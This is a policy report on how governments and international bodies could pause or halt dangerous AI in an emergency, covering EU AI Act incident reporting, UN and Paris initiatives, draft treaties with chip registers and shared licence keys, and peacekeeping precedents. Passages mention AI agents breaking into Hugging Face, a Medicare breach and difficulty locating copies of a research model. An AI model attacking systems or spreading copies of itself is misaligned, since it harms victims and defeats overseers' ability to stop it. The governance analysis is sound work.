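A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of systemic-risk models can meet their duty to report serious incidents. The time limits for reporting start when a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the signatories, but Meta refused to sign.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
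|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Until an incident is resolved, the developer has to send an update at least every four weeks. It then has to send a final report within 60 days.

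These limits can speed up disclosure but not detection. They would have changed nothing in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI told the victim as soon as it knew. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. A five-day limit would have required a report by 17 August, more than three weeks before the company wrote to Australia. But under the Code, that report would go to the AI Office, not to a victim outside the EU.

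The Act sets no such deadlines for the later steps, in which the Commission evaluates a model and reaches a decision. It does give the developer a right to be heard, normally with at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. If a developer took five days to report a cyber breach and then had two weeks to reply, 19 days would pass even if the Commission's own work took no time. That would be too late in the earlier hypothetical case, where the harm became irreversible after ten days.

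The Commission can shorten the hearing when the matter is urgent, and it may also be able to skip the evaluation. Article 93 requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk, but the clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not repeat that condition. A developer would probably challenge an order given without an evaluation, and the EU's courts have not settled the question. The Commission would do well to decide now how it reads the clause, so that its lawyers are not arguing about it in the first days of an emergency.

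#### What the Act does not reach

The Act governs what companies supply in the EU. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it does not cover military or national security uses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so these powers would probably not have applied to them.

For the same reason, the Commission cannot use Article 93 as a general emergency pause. If it ordered an American developer to withdraw a model, the company could comply by cutting off European customers while continuing to train the model and sell it elsewhere. By contrast, Anthropic responded to the US government's export-control order of June 2026 by withdrawing two models worldwide. A developer's home government usually has authority over its staff, offices and data centres, whereas the EU's main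 leverage over a foreign company is access to European customers.

That hold can still be strong. The maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, and a company with large European sales may prefer to repair a model everywhere rather than maintain a separate version for the EU. The threat of a fine would mean little to a company that sells nothing in the EU. It would also do little about a model whose weights anyone can download, since copies would remain on private machines.

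#### Staff, money and use so far

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on research funding, innovation policy and other parts of the AI Act. That year it also offered about €9 million for contractors to help assess dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That money is for routine supervision and would pay for only about three weeks of OpenAI's search through its old records. The Act creates no emergency fund and no team to enter a developer's premises and contain a system. The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve, a separate scheme, pays private firms to help the victims of large cyberattacks.

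The clearest public sign that the new rules are in use is the report OpenAI filed about the German-language wiki. The Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled any model since its enforcement powers began in August 2026, so a first order would test both the law and the office during a crisis.

### The United Nations

The United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the evidence and publish an annual report that does not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and other interested groups every year. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Panel gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set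 up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Neither body has an emergency role. The Panel could help governments agree on what counts as a dangerous capability, which would save time in a later crisis, but its yearly report is too slow to warn of an incident under way. The Panel also has no power to inspect companies, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted against the appointment of the Panel's members in February 2026.

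The Security Council has much greater legal power. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can declare a threat to international peace and require all member states to act, for instance by imposing sanctions. In principle it could tell states to shut down data centres or halt chip exports. A decision needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, both hold a veto. The Council could therefore act quickly against a dangerous system in a third country if the two agreed, but it could not order either of them to stop its own companies.

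Guterres told the Council that it has a special duty to prevent competition over new technologies from destabilising peace. He asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to verify risks, and independent oversight. The Council would need all of these before it could judge an AI emergency on evidence its members trusted.

### The network of national institutes

Several governments have institutes for testing advanced AI models, which are the closest thing to an international pool of responders. Ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. In late 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and took a more accurate one, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

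The members have run joint tests to learn how to compare results across languages and evaluate agents. This is useful practice for an emergency, when engineers from several countries might have to examine the same model and agree on what they find. Some members also have substantial resources, such as the British institute, which in 2025 had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

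But these people work for their own governments. The network has no legal power over companies, and its members have not publicly committed to send staff to one another in a crisis. The British and American institutes rely largely on voluntary agreements with developers for access to unreleased models. In 2026, membership did not give Australia early warning of the Medicare breach. Its AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only after OpenAI had written to another agency.

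A modest change would make the network more like a dedicated force. Each government could name a few engineers, clear them to handle the other governments' secrets, and agree with developers on the access they would have in an emergency. Such a team could mobilise considerably faster, but it would still need an invitation from the developer or an order from the developer's government.

### The Paris call

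On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and technology companies together to support a call on the international security of AI. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Libnanews (2026), summarising the French presidency's announcement, reports that developers undertook to disclose known risks and to provide mechanisms for interrupting their models. The signatories also support independent evaluations covering malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

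The commitment on interruption matters most for emergencies, because a legal order to stop a model cannot work if the developer has no technical way to stop it. Stopping a model can be difficult, as OpenAI found in July when it had trouble finding every copy of its research model. A useful interruption mechanism would have to include an up-to-date inventory of every copy, and someone outside the company would have to test it. For models with downloadable weights, such as many of Mistral's, the developer cannot interrupt the copies that other people run.

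The call makes a pause more feasible, but it gives no public authority the power to order one. The Élysée's announcement includes no timetable or penalties, and the developers' undertaking does not specify who may demand an interruption or on what grounds. Unless the governments add a rule on this, each company will decide for itself when to use its mechanism, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their pauses in August and September.

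The participating governments stressed different things. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute and planned to put AI high on the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured more exchanges on risk assessment but said states could supervise models in different ways. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, backed the declaration, which other governments can still join. The signatories would have to agree on much more than this to create a common emergency power. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI at all.

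### The Bridgetown summit

Two weeks later, Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. At its close on 23 November, Guterres urged UN member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from each other, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

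A year would be fast by the UN's standards. Member states agreed to set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in September 2024, then took 11 months to settle the terms and almost six more to appoint the panel's members. Those bodies can only advise and discuss, and states would have to give up far more under a framework with real oversight. Governments might agree on a set of principles within a year, but a treaty that lets an international official inspect or halt an AI system would probably take longer.

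The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also wanted stronger institutions to manage and respond to AI risks there, and an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that run AI, so that every country could use a basic amount of computing power.

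The chip pools are meant for everyday use, but if their founding rules set aside some capacity for emergencies, responders in poorer countries could examine a suspect model on machines they control. The Call to Action calls for funding but does not commit anyone to pay it.

### The arrangements compared

The table covers the position in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Forces | Funding | Authority | Activation decision | Use so far |
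|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | No staff announced | None announced | None beyond notifying the other side | Each government decides when to call, with no published threshold | None known |
| EU AI Act | AI Office staff and outside experts, but no emergency team | The Commission's ordinary budget | Power to demand information and access, and to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU | The Commission, without a veto for member states | At least one incident report received, no known restriction or recall |
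| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts who advise | No emergency fund | None | None | Not designed for emergencies |
| UN Security Council | None for AI | None for AI | Power to bind all member states | Nine of fifteen votes and no veto | Never for an AI incident |
| Network of national institutes | Evaluators who work for their own governments | National budgets | None of its own | Each government decides whether to help | Joint tests, no known emergency response |
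| Paris call | None | None announced | None, though companies promise ways to interrupt their models | Each company decides | None known |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | None | An appeal for investment | None | None | None known |

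## Proposed bodies that could order an AI pause

No existing arrangement could make an American or Chinese company stop training a model if its own government objected. Four proposals from 2025 try to change that. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff think that AI much smarter than humans would probably wipe out humanity if companies built it with today's methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that governments should build an "off switch" before they agree to use it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a pause button made up largely of controls on chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025)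 proposes a treaty under which national safety institutes judge when development must stop.

These proposals are not fully independent. Barnett and Scher also helped write the draft treaty, and the pause button proposal takes most of its mechanisms from an earlier paper that Scher co-wrote.

### A treaty run by the United States and China

The MIRI draft bans training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations need approval and are monitored. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The ban starts at a tenth of the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and at about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them on a large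 scale.

This is a standing ban that might last for decades. It also contains what an emergency pause would need, including a register of chips, on-site inspectors and officials who can order a halt.

The register would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have to keep such groups in declared facilities. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would submit a list with the location, type and number of its chips, and update it every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and run permitted models on them, but would need approval to move any of them. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

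The table shows how long a group of chips would take to reach the banned level, how easily governments could find the group, and when they are expected to have registered it, according to an appendix to the draft.

| Size in H100s | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Ease of finding it | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
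| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Possibly hard | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Hard | Year 2 |

According to the appendix, chip groups of most sizes would be registered at about the time they could reach the limit. It allows until the second year for the smallest groups, but the treaty text sets a 120-day deadline for all groups, which is probably optimistic. This would matter less in an emergency, because relatively few sites hold the vast majority of AI chips.

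#### Who decides

An Executive Council governs the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It can invite other states into its debates without giving them a vote. A Coalition Technical Body sits below the Council, which appoints the body's director-general for four years and can dismiss them.

| Decision | Who makes it | What Washington or Beijing can do |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations | US and Chinese inspectors at the site, in writing | Refuse approval |
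| Pause a monitored run, or a whole class of runs | The technical body | Veto the order |
| Tighten the limits in an emergency | The director-general, for 30 days | Refuse to extend the change |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | The Council, by consensus | Block the inspection, even on its own territory |
| Call for sanctions | The Council, by consensus | Block the call |
| Use sabotage or force | Any member state on its own | Object afterwards, when the Council reviews the action |

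The technical body can order a pause without a prior vote, which comes close to standing authority, but the government whose company receives the order can veto it. It is unclear whether that veto also applies during the 30 days of the director-general's emergency limits, and negotiators would have to settle this explicitly. If it does apply, the emergency power works only while both governments support its use. If it does not, one official could hold back both countries' AI industries for a month.

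The inspection rule is a more serious weakness. MIRI's researchers adapted it from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which one member can demand a search of another's site. Their version requires the host to grant access within 24 hours after the Council calls for an inspection, but the Council must be unanimous. China and the United States could therefore each block a search on their own territory. As a fallback, both countries would continue to gather their own intelligence, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with them.

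Council members pay the regular budget in shares they set themselves, so the two powers would at first pay for everything. The draft does not specify the total budget or the number of inspectors. Inspectors would already be at the large declared sites, so in a crisis a pause order would not have to wait for a team to travel.

The procedure is slower at an undeclared site. A government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but a training run on 10,000 H100s could pass the banned level in 28 hours. MIRI's researchers set the limit low to leave a margin, so passing it would not mean immediate disaster. A run a hundred times larger would take the same site about four months. With 100,000 chips it would take 12 days, but that many chips are hard to hide.

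A cap on training also does little about models that already exist, such as those OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. MIRI's researchers thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to help create superintelligence faster. Developers have released much more capable models since, so an emergency body would now need a clear power to stop a model from running. The draft's nearest equivalent is a rule that chips must be switched off when inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing.

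#### What happens to a state that refuses

Under the draft, members should start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, or immediately in an emergency, any member may take "Protective Actions", such as sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips or military strikes on data centres. The member taking action must have credible evidence, keep the action proportionate and publish the conditions on which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate.

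The treaty body has no troops of its own. It depends on a lead state's forces and provides a legal justification for using them. MIRI's researchers cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. A threat of that kind may be credible against a small state, but striking data centres in the United States or China, the two countries where a dangerous system is most likely to appear, would risk a war between nuclear powers.

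A member can leave with 12 months' notice. It must first surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment, and other states may still attack it if it later tries to build superintelligence. The draft's commentary admits that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

#### A start in stages

MIRI's researchers say the political will for their proposed treaty does not exist yet, so an appendix outlines a gradual route. It begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI-driven hacking. Next, officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of major training runs. The two countries then negotiate limits and test ways to verify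 them before the treaty takes effect. Two final stages cover the work needed to build superintelligence safely.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles the secure channels in this plan, but it lacks the plan's yearly reports and notice of training runs. The power to order a halt would still be two stages away in the plan.

### Safety institutes as judges

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which technical experts would judge the risk. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and evaluate models above it at intervals during training. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments "should ensure its development is paused". The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would have to include the United States and China.

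Experts disagree widely about where to set such a threshold. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the lowest is 10<sup>21</sup> operations and one of the highest, from the campaign group PauseAI, is 10<sup>25</sup>, 10,000 times as many.

The recommendations do not specify how many institutes must agree before a pause, or what happens if they disagree. This is a large gap because an institute may get full access only to models built in its own country. The others would have to accept its results, so in practice American evaluators would judge American models and Chinese evaluators would judge Chinese ones. If the British institute thought an American model was dangerous and the American institute cleared it, no one would have the authority to settle the disagreement.

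The treaty is also ambiguous about the burden of proof. Developers have to convince the institutes that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but governments have to pause it only once the institutes determine that it does. In many emergencies, evaluators would be worried but unable to prove that the risk is unacceptable. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Positive results are also hard to interpret, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. It would be better to state plainly that doubt is enough for a short pause in an emergency, even though this will sometimes stop a harmless model.

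Each government carries out the pause on its own territory, and the recommendations include no penalty for a government that does nothing. Scholefield and colleagues describe an incentive from an earlier proposal, though, in which countries that meet international standards restrict trade in AI products with countries that do not.

### Building the switch first

Barnett and Scher define an off switch as the "technical, legal, and institutional infrastructure needed to Halt on demand". They think having this ability should be uncontroversial even among people who see no reason to halt AI now. Their paper is a research agenda with about 400 questions, including what features the switch needs and what emergency plan would be suitable. It does not design a body that could order a pause.

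This approach is attractive because governments could do the slow technical work before they agree on the danger. But a government may refuse to help build a switch until it knows who will control it. If so, governments would face the question of who decides at the start of the project rather than during the crisis.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* goes further into the engineering. One of its mechanisms, offline licensing, would work as follows:

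1. An authority gives each chip a licence for a fixed number of operations.
2. The chip counts the operations it performs.
3. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down sharply until its owner enters a new licence. The authority can send this on a physical device, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.
4. The authority normally renews licences automatically, but it can refuse in an emergency.

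Under licensing, a data centre would need an authority's approval to keep running, whereas at present it can run until somebody acts to stop it. The authority could be a national regulator or a treaty body. An inspectorate modelled on those for nuclear or chemical weapons would monitor the supply of chips and chip-making tools.

Refusing to renew licences stops chips sooner when the licences are shorter. Suppose each licence covers 30 days of normal use and the expiry dates are spread evenly. If the authority refused every renewal, the last chips would stop after 30 days. Two-thirds would still be running after ten days, when harm becomes irreversible in the hypothetical emergency described earlier. One-day licences would stop almost all the chips by the next day, but a breakdown at the licensing office would stop them just as quickly.

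The technology is not ready either. Engineers could add licensing to existing chips through a software update within about a year, but a determined state could probably get around it. Tamper-proof hardware would take several years to develop. A developer might also split one large training run into many small ones, each within its allowance. Limiting how many chips can work together already looks doubtful, because researchers at Google DeepMind have trained large models over connections with about a hundredth of the usual capacity.

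### Sanctions or shared keys

Requiring a licence from a single authority gives that authority enormous power, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept one that it doesn't control. The two countries might share control instead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes two ways of enforcing a limit. In the more familiar one, a violation leads to sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council. In the other, the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key.

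MIRI's researchers mention two versions of shared control, though they left both out of their treaty text. In one, the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's large groups of chips. In the other, manufacturers could build a lock into every new chip so that it needs a regularly renewed licence approved by several countries. Each licence might carry an American and a Chinese digital signature. If China stopped signing, American chips would stop when their current licences ran out, and the United States could stop Chinese chips in the same way.

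If any holder of a shared key withholds its signature, the chips stop by themselves when their current licence expires, so no troops are needed. The key-holder can act alone, without a vote, and the accused power cannot veto the decision. Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, by contrast, the accused power can block the Council from acting.

#### What could go wrong

Because this power is so easy to use, a government might use it by mistake, after misreading an ordinary training run as dangerous or believing a forged warning. The risk of a false shutdown grows with the number of key-holders. If each had a 2 percent chance per year of withholding its key by mistake, independently of the others, there would be at least one false shutdown in about 4 percent of years with two holders and about 18 percent with ten.

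A treaty could reduce that risk by requiring only eight of ten signatures to keep the chips running. Three holders would then have to withhold their signatures by mistake at the same time to stop the chips, which would happen in about 0.1 percent of years if their mistakes were independent. The actual figure would be higher, because one false report could mislead several governments at once. Requiring three refusals would also make a deliberate stop depend on something close to a vote again.

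Coercion may be the greater obstacle. A government that could switch off a rival's data centres might threaten to do so in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. If Sullivan is right about Chinese suspicions of American proposals, Beijing would see this one as a trap, and many Americans would be just as suspicious of chips that needed a Chinese signature. The treaty could list the permitted grounds for refusing to sign, but the chips might stop long before anyone ruled on whether the grounds were genuine.

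A shutdown could also cut off essential services if hospitals, banks and electricity companies came to rely on AI running in the affected data centres. Engineers might avoid this by locking only the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. But this would not help if the danger came from a model already in use.

Finally, the keys would have to cover nearly all the world's chips. MIRI's researchers estimate that secure locks would take two to five years to develop. They also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and a licensing scheme would miss any that stayed hidden. Finke hopes for such hardware but plans for an agreement without it, in which a country's main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation.

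Shared keys are therefore worth developing, but probably not as a power to stop everything. A first version could cover only the largest training sites, exempt essential services and restore the licence after a few days unless other key-holders agreed to extend the halt.

#### How a pause would end

A limit with no agreed end may put states off signing. Finke suggests a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the term by two years or let it end. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with 12 months in the MIRI draft. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

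A drawback of setting a fixed end date is that developers can spend the pause preparing to race ahead afterwards. An emergency pause of a few weeks would give them less time to prepare.

### Objections to a pause

Most of the objections apply to a long international ban, and some are much weaker against a short pause.

Governments could abuse the controls. Tracking chips, interviewing researchers and banning some kinds of research would give a state new ways to control its citizens. MIRI's researchers acknowledge this but think the present course is more dangerous, because a company that succeeded in controlling a superintelligence might leave that control with one to ten people. That argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near. To limit abuse, they also propose narrow powers, transparency and joint control by several countries. The Council's consensus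 rule would protect the United States and China from each other, but smaller countries would have no vote against the two of them together.

Critics can also point to secret facilities. The largest data centres are hard to conceal because they use as much power as a small city and satellites can see their power lines. To find smaller sites, the draft relies on intelligence, sales records and whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. The smaller the site, the less confident members can be of detecting it, and better training methods will make small sites more useful. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take less than 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without any monitoring.

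For this reason, the draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient. MIRI's researchers say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative for a ban lasting decades. A pause of weeks or months would not need them, because training methods would improve little in that time.

MIRI's researchers accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful technology, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead in AI. They would keep existing models in use and make exceptions for uses such as medical systems and self-driving cars. A brief pause would cause far smaller losses, though a company that stopped just before a major release could still lose a great deal.

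Distrust is a harder problem. MIRI's researchers expect Washington and Beijing each to assume the other is hiding chips, so both would have inspectors at declared sites and keep their own intelligence efforts. A government also has little reason to pause alone. The researchers estimated that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the two countries would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. That is too short for MIRI's purposes but ample for an emergency pause, which could therefore begin with just two countries.

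### Before a crisis or after one

Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, argued in March 2026 that states will accept binding rules on AI only after a crisis, so they should prepare treaties and crisis mandates now. Scholefield and colleagues think people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents.

MIRI's researchers, who have prepared a draft text in advance, warn against waiting for a crisis. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control every place where it might run. While governments wait, chips spread to more places and states may build secret facilities.

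A ready-made treaty would speed up the decision, but it would not produce a chip register or a lock. If the United States and China signed the MIRI draft on the first day of a crisis, they would still have 120 days to complete their lists. They could switch off the largest known sites much sooner, because each government could send its own officials and intelligence services could find large data centres within days or weeks. This would be a crude pause that the two sides could only partly verify, and it is probably the most that a crisis mandate could achieve without earlier work on hardware and inspections. The break-ins of 2026 were not a large enough shock to produce even such a pause.

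According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower AI development at the 2026 World Economic Forum but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for independent evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. OpenAI has also suggested a US-led international body that would include China. Washington might accept such a body more readily under American leadership, but Beijing would probably want an equal say over any order to stop.

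Trump, Meta and Nvidia oppose coordinated limits on AI. Trump has rejected global regulation, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. Trump's government would hold one of the two vetoes in MIRI's Council. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, so a system of shared keys would need either its cooperation or a law requiring it to build the locks into its chips.

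## Standby troops: UN lists, EU Battlegroups and the West African force

MIRI's draft treaty relies on its members' own forces to act against a state that refuses to halt. Peacekeeping organisations have tried to avoid the same dependence since 1945 by asking governments to promise soldiers before a crisis. Many governments have put units on a UN list. EU governments have trained units that can deploy once every EU member agrees. West African governments have pledged troops to a regional force that a strong neighbour usually leads.

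### Lists of troops at the United Nations

Article 43 of the UN Charter obliges every member state to make armed forces, assistance and rights of passage available to the Security Council when the Council calls for them. Each government was supposed to conclude a special agreement specifying what it would provide and how ready its forces would be, but none has ever done so.

The military chiefs of the five permanent members reported in April 1947 that they could not agree on the principles. The Soviet Union wanted each of the five to provide forces of the same size and type. The other four wanted contributions of comparable overall value, so that a naval power could send mostly ships. The Cold War ended the talks. The Council therefore has the legal authority to order military action but no forces of its own, and it has to look for volunteers each time.

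Under the UN's standby arrangements of the early 1990s, governments told UN officials which units they might lend and how soon those units could leave, but each kept the right to refuse. The United States gave the UN only a list of military capabilities for planning and did not set aside any troops, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A U.N. Rapid Reaction Force?* from 1995.

#### Rwanda, 1994

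The UN had a small mission in Rwanda when the genocide began in April 1994. The Security Council had set it up the previous October to help monitor a peace agreement. Belgium withdrew its contingent after Rwandan government soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, and on 21 April the Council cut the mission from about 2,500 soldiers to 270. On 17 May it authorised an increase to 5,500.

Nineteen governments had troops on the standby list at the time. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali told the Council in January 1995 that none of them had agreed to contribute. An independent inquiry commissioned by the UN later found that on 25 July, 69 days after the Council's decision, the mission had only 550 soldiers, a tenth of the authorised number. By then the killers had murdered about 800,000 people.

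The delay had other causes besides the list. The Council took 40 days from the start of the killing to decide on a larger mission, and the genocide lasted about 100 days. A ready force that left on 17 May could have saved many people, but it would have been too late for many others. Some African governments offered soldiers, but the soldiers lacked vehicles and equipment, which richer countries were slow to supply.

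France moved much faster, sending troops into Rwanda on 23 June, the day after the Council authorised a French-led operation. But France had armed and supported the government whose followers were carrying out the genocide, and critics accuse it of letting many of the killers escape through the zone it controlled. A lead state can act within a day because it makes its own decisions, which also leaves other states little control over what it does.

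Laegreid notes in a study of the Rwanda mission that the standby list gave UN officials a clearer overview of the troops that might be available. This is useful for planning, but the governments had promised only to provide information.

Boutros-Ghali proposed a UN rapid reaction force in January 1995. Some governments objected that using it in internal conflicts would erode state sovereignty, according to *Special Committee calls for careful study of 'rapid reaction force'* (1995). In its reply in February, the Security Council gave first priority to improving the existing standby arrangements, which had produced no troops for Rwanda nine months earlier. The Council did not specifically mention the proposal.

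### The EU Battlegroups

European governments went further by training particular units together and keeping them on call. Their model was Operation Artemis in 2003, when the EU sent about 2,000 troops to Bunia in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DR Congo) at the UN's request. The EU launched the operation 13 days after the Security Council authorized it. France, the lead state, planned it at its own headquarters, lobbied other governments for support and supplied 1,785 of the soldiers, according to *Fit for what?* (Marchi Balossi-Restelli, 2011).

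Britain, France and Germany proposed the Battlegroups in February 2004. Each is built around an infantry battalion and has about 1,500 troops. Two were to be on call at any time, for six months each. The EU aimed to decide on an operation within five days of approving an outline plan and to have soldiers on the ground ten days later. They could stay for 30 days, or for 120 if resupplied. The system became fully operational on 1 January 2007, but the EU has never sent a Battlegroup into a crisis.

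An EU Battlegroup is a dedicated force without standing authority to deploy. All EU governments must first agree, and each country contributing troops must also approve the deployment under its own law, which in Germany means a vote in parliament.

#### The refusal over DR Congo

In October 2008 the UN's peacekeepers in eastern DR Congo came under severe strain as fighting spread around Goma. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked the EU for a force to fill the gap until UN reinforcements arrived. The EU had designed its Battlegroups for almost exactly this job. Two were on call, one British and one led by Germany, with about 3,000 troops between them available at 15 days' notice. EU foreign ministers discussed the Congo on 10 November but did not send either Battlegroup.

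The table summarises the positions that Marchi Balossi-Restelli reconstructs from public statements, interviews and other studies.

| Government | Position | Reasons and circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, on call | Against | Iraq and Afghanistan had stretched its army. It also doubted that an EU force could work beside the UN's under a separate command |
| Germany, on call | Against | Economic crisis, few spare troops, a national election in 2009, and little interest in the region |
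| France, chairing the EU | In favour at first, later sceptical | It came to prefer diplomacy |
| Belgium | In favour | It was ready to send 500 troops |
| Sweden | Apparently ready | Its own Battlegroup had finished its turn in June, and it needed a headquarters, which Britain would not lend |
| Netherlands | No objection | It was open to using its armed forces |

The rota had put two governments on duty that did not want to go. Sweden and Belgium were more willing, but Sweden's turn had ended a few months earlier and Belgium's was not due until the second half of 2009. *From EU Battlegroups to Rapid Deployment Capacity* (Meyer, van Osch and Reykers, 2024) cites internal papers from 2004 in which officials argued that the EU would need more than two groups on call, in case a government used its veto or two crises came at once. EU governments nevertheless set the maximum at two.

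The EU acted in Congo within two weeks in 2003, when it had no standing units, but did not deploy there in 2008, when it had two trained groups on call. Both decisions required unanimity, but in 2003 France wanted the operation enough to do most of the work. It hoped to show that Europe could act without the United States and to keep its influence in central Africa. Neither Britain nor Germany had a comparable reason to go in 2008.

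#### Libya and the missing request

NATO was already running the air campaign in Libya when, on 1 April 2011, EU member states approved a military operation to support humanitarian aid. A Battlegroup was one of the options. But the member states made the launch depend on a request from the UN's humanitarian office, which never came, so no EU government had to refuse in public to deploy.

*No supply without demand* (Reykers, 2016) examines Libya and the later interventions in Mali and the Central African Republic. In all three, once a rapid military response became urgent, the governments that started the intervention did not even consider the Battlegroups. An earlier refusal like Germany's therefore explains only part of the record, because a force also goes unused if the governments in a hurry don't think it worth asking for.

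#### Money, transport, rivals and will

Officials and researchers offer four main explanations, which are easier to judge separately.

A shortage of transport aircraft would have made deploying a Battlegroup slower and more expensive, but not impossible. Marchi Balossi-Restelli cites an estimate that moving one Battlegroup could take about 200 flights by C-130 cargo planes. The EU countries had only four of the larger C-17s, all owned by Britain, one of the two countries on call in 2008. Shortages of helicopters and transport aircraft had also delayed an EU operation in Chad. But Artemis had reached a town more than 6,000 kilometres from Brussels with a similar number of troops.

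Cost gave contributing states a strong reason to refuse. Under the EU's rule that "costs lie where they fall", the countries that send troops pay nearly all the expenses. Sweden is believed to have spent well over €130 million on its part of the Nordic Battlegroup in the first half of 2008, just to prepare it and keep it ready, according to EUISS (2013), the EU's security studies institute. The group had close to 3,000 soldiers, about twice the standard size. A common fund covered some headquarters and support costs, but a committee had to approve many items case by case. Still, cost cannot be the whole explanation, because Sweden had just paid this bill and apparently wanted to go to Congo anyway.

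Governments that were determined to act could move faster through rival coalitions. Witney (2013) observed that when armed groups advanced in Mali in early 2013, the EU kept planning a training mission and left the dangerous part to France. France could send its own army on its president's order, so it had little reason to wait for a unanimous EU vote that might bring it other countries' soldiers.

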